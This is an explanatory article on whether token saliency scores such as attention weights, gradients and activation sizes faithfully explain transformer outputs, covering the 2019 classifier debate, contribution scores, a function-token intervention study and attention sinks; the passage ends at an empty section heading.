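# Token saliency as an explanation: when the tokens that stand out do not carry the information a model uses

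## What token scores measure and how a transformer moves information

Token saliency is a general name for scores that make some parts of a neural network's input stand out. A token is one unit of that input, such as a word or piece of a word, a patch of an image, or a vector that encodes part of a graph. Researchers compute a score for each token from the network's internals and colour the tokens by score. Readers of the resulting heat map often assume that the network based its output on the bright tokens. Experimenters have tested that assumption in text classifiers, language models, and models that take in images or graphs, mostly by removing tokens and checking whether the output changes. Some conspicuous tokens turned out to be dispensable, others carried real content, and in some cases the information the network used was in tokens that did not stand out.

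*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) contains an early and much-copied heat map. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a network to translate English into French and drew a grid for single sentences, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. Each cell's brightness shows a weight between 0 and 1, which is the share that English position received when the network produced that French word. For "European Economic Area", the bright cells run in reverse order, matching "zone" with "Area". Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such grids show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

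This reading is close to right for translation. A later tutorial, *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), concludes that attention models word alignment implicitly but imperfectly. The recurrent network behind the original grid, however, read each sentence word by word in both directions, so the vector at each English position already held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on nearby words. A bright cell therefore marks a position, and the word on the axis is a label added by whoever drew the figure.

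In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) identify two assumptions needed to read such a map as an explanation. The first is that the vector at a position still corresponds to the token that entered there, at any depth in the network. The second is that the weights track the flow of meaningful content. In their example, a map shows "Labradoodle" drawing heavily on "dog", and an analyst infers that this part of the network captures the relation between a breed and its species. Both assumptions concern the mechanism, so checking them requires examining the arithmetic of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

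### From tokens to an output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a table. Image patches and pieces of a graph are not in that table, so a separate component computes their vectors. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, keeping one per position. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

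Each layer makes two updates. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, write them as follows for the layout common in today's language models, with $\ell$ counting the layers:

$$\tilde h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h^{\ell-1})), \qquad h^{\ell} = \tilde h^{\ell} + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(\tilde h^{\ell}))$$

Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Attn is the attention step, which gathers information from other positions. FFN is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, so attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Attn and FFN each add their result to the existing hidden state through a residual connection. After the last layer, a language model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

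The attention step runs in several parallel units called heads, eight per layer in the original model. In each head, learned matrices turn every hidden state into a query, a key and a value vector. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and converts the comparisons into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

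Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the queries and keys. In a model that generates text, the sum runs only over positions up to $i$, since later tokens do not exist yet. An encoder such as BERT, a widely studied text model from 2018, includes positions on both sides. The output of the head at position $i$ is then a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

The vector $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value of token $j$. Another learned matrix produces it by mapping the token's value vector back to the size of a hidden state. The layer sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the total to the hidden state at $i$.

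A heat map of attention shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ but not the $\tilde v_j$. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a head's total attention is the same even when there is little information to collect. A common explanation of attention sinks starts from this constraint. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the query.

### Three ways for a token to stand out

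The simplest score is attention received, which is the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ on token $j$, averaged over the positions $i$ that attend to it and often over heads and layers as well. It measures the share of attention that goes to token $j$'s position. The score is not tied to a particular output, so for a given input it stays the same whichever candidate answer one wants to explain. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) also stresses that attention weights describe one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other tokens.

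To compute gradient size, the analyst starts instead from one number the model outputs, such as the score $f_c$ for the answer "positive", and computes how fast it would change if a token's input vector $x_i$ moved slightly. The length of that gradient, $\|\partial f_c/\partial x_i\|$, measures how sensitive the output is to the token, taking into account the whole path from input to output. Sensitivity is different from effect. If the output is $3x$ and $x$ is zero, the gradient is 3 even though the input has added nothing. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0. Bastings and Filippova reserve the word "saliency" for scores of this second kind, though it is also used more loosely for all of these scores.

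Activation size is the length of a token's hidden state vector at a given layer, or the size of its largest entries. By itself, it does not show where the vector's content goes. Researchers call it a massive activation when a few dimensions of a hidden state hold very large values. A token with a massive activation does not necessarily dominate the tokens that draw on it, because the normalisation before the attention step removes most of the difference in scale, and the value matrix may pass on little of what is left. A token can therefore have a very large hidden state and a very small value vector. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) lists both traits among the known properties of attention sinks.

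The three scores can disagree about the same token because one measures a share of weight, another a rate of change and the third a length. An attribution is a score meant to give each input token its share of the responsibility for an output. A saliency score is an attribution only if somebody shows that it tracks that responsibility.

### Stored information and used information

The phrase "the token carries information" can mean two things. The token's hidden state stores a piece of information if an analyst can decode it from the vector. The model uses that information if removing or replacing it changes the output.

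Suppose the hidden states in a classifier of film reviews store whether a review is in the past tense. If changing the tense doesn't change the verdict, the classifier does not use that information for this verdict, though it may use it for some other task. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the experimenters inject a perturbation into a model's hidden states and check whether the model reports the perturbation's position. They point out that the hidden states may contain information about the perturbation that does not appear in the answer.

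High attention, a large gradient or a large activation does not by itself show that a token's vector carries information or that the model uses it. A head may attend strongly to a vector that holds little information, or copy information that later layers do not use. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, rather than merely looking plausible to a human reader, so a claim that a token-based explanation is faithful is a claim about what information the model used.

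### What one token adds to an attention output

The weighted sum above shows how a heat map can mislead. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short vector adds little to the sum. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$, instead of the weight. This measure accounts for the vector's length but not its direction, so it misses cancellation between vectors that point in opposite directions.

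Cunningham and Muça Cirone include direction as well. They project each weighted value onto the output and divide by the squared length of the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The contribution of token $j$ is thus the product of its attention weight, the ratio of its projected value's length to the output's length, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. The weighted values sum to $o_i$, so their dot products with $o_i$ sum to $\|o_i\|^2$ and the contributions sum to one. Unlike attention weights, contributions can be negative.

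Take a head with three tokens A, B and C and, for simplicity, vectors with two dimensions.

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value | Weighted value | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (0.05, 0) | (0.04, 0) | 0.23 | 0.88 | 16% |
| B | 0.15 | (1, 0) | (0.15, 0) | 4.66 | 0.88 | 62% |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.10) | 9.31 | 0.47 | 22% |

The weighted values add up to an output of (0.19, 0.10). A heat map would show A bright and the other two almost dark, yet A supplies about a sixth of the output and B more than half. By the lengths of the weighted values alone, C would account for 34% of the total, but it contributes 22% because its value points well away from the output.

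If A's value is reversed to (−0.05, 0) and everything else stays the same, the output becomes (0.11, 0.10) and the contributions become roughly −20%, 75% and 45%. The heat map does not change, even though A, which receives four fifths of the attention, now contributes negatively to the output.

Different heat maps can also produce the same output. Add a fourth token D to the original example, with a projected value of (0.5, 1), halfway between the values of B and C. Weights of 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 and 0 on A, B, C and D give the output (0.19, 0.10), and so do weights of 0.80, 0.10, 0 and 0.10, even though D has no weight in the first map and C has none in the second. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that when a sequence has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT), there are in general infinitely many sets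 of attention weights that yield exactly the same output.

The contribution score divides up the output of one head, or of all the heads in a layer if it is computed by projecting onto their sum. It leaves out what the residual connection carries past the attention step and what the feed-forward network does with the result. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues on similar grounds that attention weights are only one part of a layer, and proposes a score that covers the entire layer. But no score for a single layer can show whether later layers use its output. Even if a token contributes 62% of a head's output vector, the final answer may depend on that vector heavily or hardly at all.

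### Why a late position no longer stands for its own token

The example's assumption that each of the vectors A, B and C belongs to one input token holds only in the first layer. After that, every hidden state also contains whatever earlier attention steps have added to it.

Suppose a classifier reads "The film was not good" and bases its output on a special token after the last word. In the first layer, the position of "good" takes 40% of its new content from "not" and keeps 60% of its own. In the second layer, the special token puts a weight of 0.90 on "good" and 0.02 on "not". Ignoring the value matrices and counting only these shares, the special token receives 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 of "not" through the position of "good" and 0.02 directly, for a total of 0.38, compared with 0.54 of "good" itself. The second-layer heat map highlights only "good", so an analyst might conclude that the classifier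 overlooked the negation, even though information from "not" reached the special token through the position of "good".

In a deep model this happens dozens of times. Nothing in the design counteracts it because, as Jaiswal and colleagues observe, a standard transformer looks up a token's identity only once, at the input. If two different tokens end up with nearly the same hidden state, later layers have no other source of information to tell them apart.

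It is not entirely clear how far this mixing goes in practice. Abdelhalim and colleagues compared hidden states with the input vectors at the same positions, and report that the similarity drops substantially by the middle layers. Brunner and colleagues report a milder effect in BERT, where a token's share of its own hidden state shrinks with every layer but usually remains the largest single share, and a simple learned map can still recover most of the input words from the last layer. These findings are compatible because a vector can change direction and still contain recoverable information about its starting point. The assumption that a position keeps its token therefore fails because the position also holds much other information, even though the word's identity is often still stored there. A high score at that position may be due to any of this information.

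The movement of information between positions affects experiments as much as heat maps. Deleting a word from the input removes it before any information has moved. Blanking the same position at layer 20 removes whatever information has gathered there by then, including some from other words, but leaves what has already been copied from the original word to other positions.

### Tests for stored and used information

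Ablation means removing or blanking a token or a component and checking whether the output changes. The experimenter may delete the token from the input, overwrite its hidden state or set its value vectors to zero. A change in the output suggests that the model used the ablated part, but Bastings and Filippova caution that an altered input may disturb a model simply because it resembles nothing in the training data. An unchanged output is ambiguous too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that removing one feature at a time ignores correlations between features. If two tokens hold the same fact, removing either one alone may not change the output.

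Swapping avoids some of this. The experimenter replaces a token, or its hidden state at some layer, with its counterpart from a different input instead of removing it. For example, the vector for "Rome" might replace the vector for "Paris". If the answer changes to fit the replacement, the model used the information stored there.

Attention knockout tests whether information travels along a particular path by stopping chosen positions from drawing on chosen others and checking whether the output suffers. The tokens themselves stay in place. One way to block a path is to set the comparison score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. Vaswani and colleagues use this method to keep a position from drawing on later tokens. The remaining weights then grow so that they still sum to one, so knocking out a token differs from zeroing its value. In the example with three tokens, setting the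 value of A to zero gives an output of (0.15, 0.10). Blocking attention to A instead raises the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and gives (0.75, 0.50), which has the same direction but is five times as long.

Linear probes test whether a model's hidden states store a given property. The analyst trains a linear map to predict the property from the hidden states, as Brunner and colleagues did for the input word, and checks its accuracy on unseen examples. If the probe succeeds and a control, such as one with shuffled labels, does much worse, then the property is decodable, but this does not show that the model uses it.

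The logit lens also decodes hidden states, but without any new training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's own final projection, which turns hidden states into scores for the words in its vocabulary. The scores show which word the hidden state would yield if the computation stopped there. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a visualisation tool, displays such decoded words in a grid, with one cell for each layer and position. A sensible word in a cell is evidence of stored information, but a meaningless word is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the projection fits the last layer and earlier layers may encode the same content in another form.

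## Attention in text classifiers, and the same test on language models

In 2019 three papers set off a dispute over whether attention weights explain a classifier's output. Most of the classifiers they studied were simpler than transformers. An encoder, usually a recurrent network like that of Bahdanau and colleagues, produces one hidden state per word, and an attention layer passes a weighted sum of these states to an output layer. Such a model has only one set of weights over the words, so an analyst can draw a single heat map without choosing among heads and layers.

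In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) expected a faithful heat map of attention weights to have two properties. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different output. They tested both properties on models that classified film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug reactions and hospital discharge summaries, answered questions about short texts, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

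They compared the attention weights with gradients, computed while holding the attention weights fixed, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With a bidirectional LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and class.

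When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients on IMDB film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspect the difference arises because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 in τ on average. The low τ values for attention are therefore probably not just an artefact of long reviews, which contain many irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is mostly noise. All three measures rank the same words, so this noise would also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace concede that attention may still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a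 ground truth.

In other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model and left everything else alone. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. They found a second set of weights that favoured "was" and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

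Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of every test text 100 times. For many texts with a sharply peaked heat map, shuffling made little difference to the model's output. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

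Discharge summaries that the model labelled as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling their attention weights changed the output considerably, and the search found few good alternatives. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words identify these patients almost with certainty, so the output drops if attention moves elsewhere.

### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that reach the attention layer, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the important words in the original text. Their classifiers assigned questions to one of ten topics or predicted a review's rating as one of five or ten classes. To test a vector, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and ran the output layer again.

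Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two attention weights differed by 0.4. In models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84.2% to 89.6% of test texts, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the topic.

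They next removed vectors one after another, starting with the most attended, until the predicted class changed. They compared this order with three others: random, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient times the weight. If attention ranks importance well, no other order should change the prediction much sooner.

Ranking vectors by attention did better than random order but often much worse than ranking them by gradient. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order to change the prediction for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. However, attention was better at finding a single decisive vector in 14 of all 24 models, where removing the most attended vector changed the prediction more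 often than removing the one with the largest gradient.

Many predictions did not change until most of the vectors had been removed. In several combinations of model, dataset and removal order, the median text needed all or nearly all of its vectors removed before the prediction changed. This is hard to reconcile with a heat map in which a few bright words determine the prediction, especially for models that attend to hundreds of words.

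The recurrent encoder explains part of this result. It apparently spread the evidence over many positions, so removing a few highly attended ones left enough of it elsewhere. When Serrano and Smith replaced it with an encoder that combines each word only with its close neighbours, predictions changed after far fewer removals, and with no encoder they changed sooner still. Without an encoder, even under the slowest of the four removal orders, only 12.4% of Amazon reviews required removing more than half of the words. Attention in the models without an encoder also ranked the word vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

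### What a second heat map proves

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but disputed their conclusion from the alternative heat maps. They argued that the original attention weights can still be a true account of what the model did, even if another set of weights gives the same output.

Different weights can give the same output in a transformer's attention head too, but in a binary classifier such alternatives are especially easy to find. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight and $\theta$ the weights of the output layer. The output is then

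$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta\cdot h_t$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each position contributes a single number $s_t$, and the output depends only on their weighted average. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and so 179 weights. They only have to sum to one and produce the right average, which leaves a great many solutions.

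Suppose that "waste" and "was" both have $s_t = -5$, because the encoder has copied the negative sentiment to the neighbouring position, and that "film" has $s_t = 1$. Weights of 0.9 on "waste" and 0.1 on "film" give an average of −4.4 and an output of 0.01. Moving the 0.9 weight from "waste" to "was" gives the same output. But if the original weights are kept and the hidden state at "waste" is replaced with a neutral one ($s_t = 0$), the output rises to 0.52. The model therefore used the information at "waste", even though the same information was available at "was".

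The shuffling results are harder to dismiss, because if most random arrangements of the weights give nearly the same output, the learned arrangement matters little for that text. This happens when the hidden states are similar, and Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), whose work Bastings and Filippova summarise, found high similarity among LSTM hidden states. When they trained models to keep the states more distinct, removing highly attended positions changed the prediction more easily.

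Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention is informative in a particular model. The simplest trains the classifier with uniform attention weights instead of learned ones and checks whether it performs worse. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets from the remaining tests. Some of the original evidence against attention therefore came from tasks that the model could do nearly as well without learned attention weights.

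In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared their heat maps. The maps were quite stable for short film-review sentences (the SST dataset). They differed widely between training runs for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so finding a very different map by deliberate search is less remarkable for those summaries.

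The diagnostic test takes the attention weights from a trained LSTM and uses them as fixed weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The last test trains a complete adversarial model instead of searching for new weights one text at a time. For each text, the training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

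where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The first term, the total variation distance, keeps the outputs close. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, rewards different attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. One set of parameters now has to produce the misleading heat maps for all texts.

The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets that remained. In the last four columns, the context-free model uses uniform weights, weights it learned itself, the original LSTM's weights or the adversary's.

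| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Context-free, uniform | Context-free, own weights | Context-free, LSTM weights | Context-free, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

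On every dataset, the context-free model did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned on its own. The LSTM's weights are therefore not arbitrary, and tend to favour words that are informative for the task. But the test does not show which words the LSTM itself relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the importance that the test measures as independent of the model.

The adversarial models partly support both sides. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train a model with clearly different attention (an average divergence above 0.4) and an F1 score about as high as the original's. When they pushed the divergence further, the effect on the score varied widely by dataset. An adversary with a divergence of 0.615 still scored 0.905 on IMDB, while a divergence of 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690 on diabetes. Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search exaggerates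 how freely attention can vary, but on some tasks it can vary a great deal even in a single consistent model.

The same IMDB adversary shows that an accurate model can have a misleading heat map. The context-free model scored 0.700 with the adversary's weights and 0.863 with uniform ones, yet the adversary itself classified reviews as well as the original LSTM. Its encoder had presumably carried the evidence to positions whose own words reveal little. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, but the architecture allows it. Bastings and Filippova cite a related experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to put little attention on certain words while demonstrably relying on them.

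Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible to a reader, several can be acceptable for the same output, and testing them requires human judges. They agree that if an explanation has to be faithful to the model, their adversarial results should concern anyone who expects a heat map to give the one true explanation.

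### Attribution when token importance is the question

Bastings and Filippova observed that the 2019 papers were mostly about which input tokens mattered for a prediction, with the aim of helping developers understand their models. They argued that attention is the wrong tool for this, because attribution methods already address the question directly and usually follow the whole computation from input to output. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one additional backward pass through the network.

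Gradients have a weakness of their own, which is that they can shrink towards zero when a model is very confident, even for words that made it confident. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Bastings and Filippova review, addresses this by starting from a neutral input $b$, such as all zeros, and moving in $m$ steps to the real input $x$. The score of token $i$ is its average gradient along the way times the distance its vector has moved:

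$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)\cdot(x_i - b_i)$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Occlusion ablates one token at a time, which takes one run of the model per token plus one for the intact text.

Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any particular method, and they acknowledge that some attribution methods have given unreliable results. They add that scores for single tokens can hardly explain a deep network fully, because such scores leave out how tokens interact. They do not object to studying what attention does inside a model. They caution against generalising from text classifiers, because translation models become much worse with uniform attention weights. But even for translation, they cite a 2019 comparison by Ding and colleagues in which attribution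 methods matched words across languages better than attention did.

More recent results on language models support testing each method on the model and data it will be used with. *ICE* (2026) compares the tokens that an attribution method selects with randomly selected ones and reports how often the method wins, so a win rate below 50% is worse than chance. Attention had a win rate of 94.9% for the language model Qwen on IMDB reviews but only 15.8% for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on French text. Gradients were no more reliable, with a win rate of 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on one dataset of sentence pairs and 14.8% for GPT-2 on French. In one failure, the method selected the word "a" in a review and ignored the adjectives "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". Bastings and Filippova's argument shows that attribution methods are designed for the right purpose, but not that a given method works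 for a given model.

### Raising attention inside language models

The classifiers in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer over their words, or one over words and another over sentences. Language models have many layers, and changing the weights in one changes the hidden states that later layers receive. Dangal and Shakya (2026) applied the same test to GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models with about one and three billion parameters. Their July 2026 preprint, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, grew out of Dangal's student project.

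Function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, occur every few words. Dangal and Shakya proposed that they might act as a chain of relays that keeps earlier context available. If the relay works through attention, making the model attend more to function tokens should help it use that context.

They first checked whether the models depend on these tokens. They replaced the prepositions in a stretch of text before a target word and measured how far the target's probability fell, then did the same with an equal number of random content words. In OPT, replacing prepositions lowered the probability more at 16 of 21 distances. With a stretch of 50 tokens, for example, it fell by 0.094, against 0.063 for content words. Prepositions had the larger effect at only 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2, and at none in the smaller LLaMA. The estimates are noisy, since repeating the experiment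 with identical settings changed some of them by up to a factor of two.

Inserting commas near likely clause boundaries reduced GPT-2's probability for a target 80 tokens away by 0.007, while inserting random content words reduced it by 0.029. But the content words were inserted at random positions, so the smaller drop with commas may be partly due to their placement.

For the main experiment, Dangal and Shakya added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the comparison score of every function token, in all layers and heads. A value of 2 multiplies a token's unnormalised weight by about 7.4, but the weights must still sum to one, and the measured change was much smaller. Average attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT, a relative increase of 16%, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA, a relative increase of 24%.

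| Model | Reported effect of raising attention to function tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement, at most +0.33 percentage points |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | +2.82 points at distance 15, −1.53 at distance 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Harm of up to 5.03 points, from only two random seeds |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing without affecting it, and that function tokens help through what their hidden states contain. The results are evidence against a simple version of the relay hypothesis, in which more attention to function tokens means better use of context, but they are weak evidence for the broader conclusion, for several reasons.

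The most serious problem is that the paper reports changes in "degradation" without defining the term for this experiment. Its only formula for degradation describes how attention weights fall with distance. If the experiment used that formula, it measured attention again, not the models' behaviour. Dangal and Shakya also checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although their argument depends most on the missing benefits at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. They acknowledge that the increase may not have reached that far. They used only two random seeds for each LLaMA model.

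Even with a clear outcome measure, the intervention would not separate attention from content, because raising the scores in every layer also changes the hidden states that build up at function tokens from one layer to the next. Raising the scores uniformly across all heads may help in some heads and do harm in others, which leaves open whether the model uses the attention that particular heads normally give these tokens. The study also did not measure how much the function tokens contributed to the attention output.

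A final experiment tested recall by giving the models four facts about people with invented names and checking whether they ranked the correct name above the other three. Chance accuracy was 25%. When the fact was 10 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 36.0% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 35.5%. At 80 tokens, OPT reached 84.0% and LLaMA 58.5%.

In this comparison, OPT recalled more than LLaMA, and its attention also declined less with distance. By 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the decline does not predict recall, but this result suggests the opposite. Their conclusion is better supported by the fact that both models' recall improved with distance while their average attention fell, although changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

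Average attention jumped at exactly 100 tokens, to about 3.7 times its level at five tokens in the smaller LLaMA and 2.6 times in OPT. Dangal and Shakya traced the jump to their sampling, which at that distance had included the first token of the text, a well-known attention sink. They excluded that distance from their analysis.

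## The first token in language models

In most language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than any other, whatever that token is. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured this on sequences of 64 tokens. They counted an attention head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink, as did 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters.

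The content of the text has little effect on whether a head has a sink. When Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B random tokens instead of sentences, 91% of heads still had one. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter threshold of 0.8 to the LLaMA 3.1 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of heads met it, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. An attention heat map for such a model often shows one bright column at the left edge and little else.

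### How a token becomes a sink

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced step by step how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. The process involves massive activations, and the researchers call a token with these activations a spike token. In a given model, massive activations recur in the same few dimensions of the hidden state, which are the model's sink dimensions.

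The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. The attention step therefore applies the same linear map to its hidden state in every prompt. In trained models, this map turns the hidden state towards one direction, the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry of seven models in first position, and over 98% of the entries in each model became spike tokens. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose input vectors had probably changed little during training. In later positions, vocabulary entries rarely became spike tokens.

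An early feed-forward network then amplifies the trigger direction. In Llama models, this network computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the normalised hidden state, the three $W$ are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. In Llama 2 7B it has little effect on spike tokens, so each entry of the output is approximately a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$. In a sink dimension $k$, a single direction dominates this sum:

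$$\text{FFN}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here $s$ is the unit vector in the trigger direction, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the hidden state. The factor $\lambda_k$ is exceptionally large in the sink dimensions. Because the cosine is squared, a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets 81 times the value of a token with a cosine of 0.1. All sink dimensions share nearly the same trigger direction, so their values rise together in almost fixed ratios.

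In Llama 2 7B, this amplification happens in the second of 32 layers, and in Qwen3 8B, it happens in the seventh of 36. The residual connection carries the large values onward. Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the sink dimensions, so the massive activations persist until one or a few layers near the end cancel them with values of the opposite sign.

Before each attention step, however, the model normalises the hidden state $h$ to $\sqrt{d}\,h/\|h\|$. Suppose hidden states had only four dimensions, and the first two were sink dimensions. If two spike tokens had the hidden states (1000, 500, 1, −2) and (2000, 1000, 3, 1), both would be about (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) after normalisation, and the small entries that distinguished them would practically vanish. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2 7B, where the hidden states of different spike tokens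 have cosine similarities close to 1 after the amplification. A probe could still find a token's identity if it is stored in the small entries of the hidden state, but the attention step can hardly use it because it works with the normalised vector.

Each head computes a spike token's key and value from this nearly constant vector, so within a head they are nearly constant too. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in LLaMA3-8B are unusually short, which would lower the token's comparison scores, but the small angle between these keys and the queries more than makes up for this. If a sink's score is 8 higher than each of the other 999 tokens' scores, its attention weight is $e^8/(e^8+999)$, or 0.75. In other heads, the queries are not especially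 close to the spike token's key, and attention depends on what the tokens contain.

Full stops and newlines can become spike tokens in the same way. In early layers they attend mostly to themselves, so the attention step acts on them much as it does on a first token. The only kind of input on which Gu and colleagues found no sinks in LLaMA and Mistral models was a single token repeated throughout. The mechanism also explains this result, because every position then has the same hidden state and massive activations, so attention spreads over all of them.

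### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

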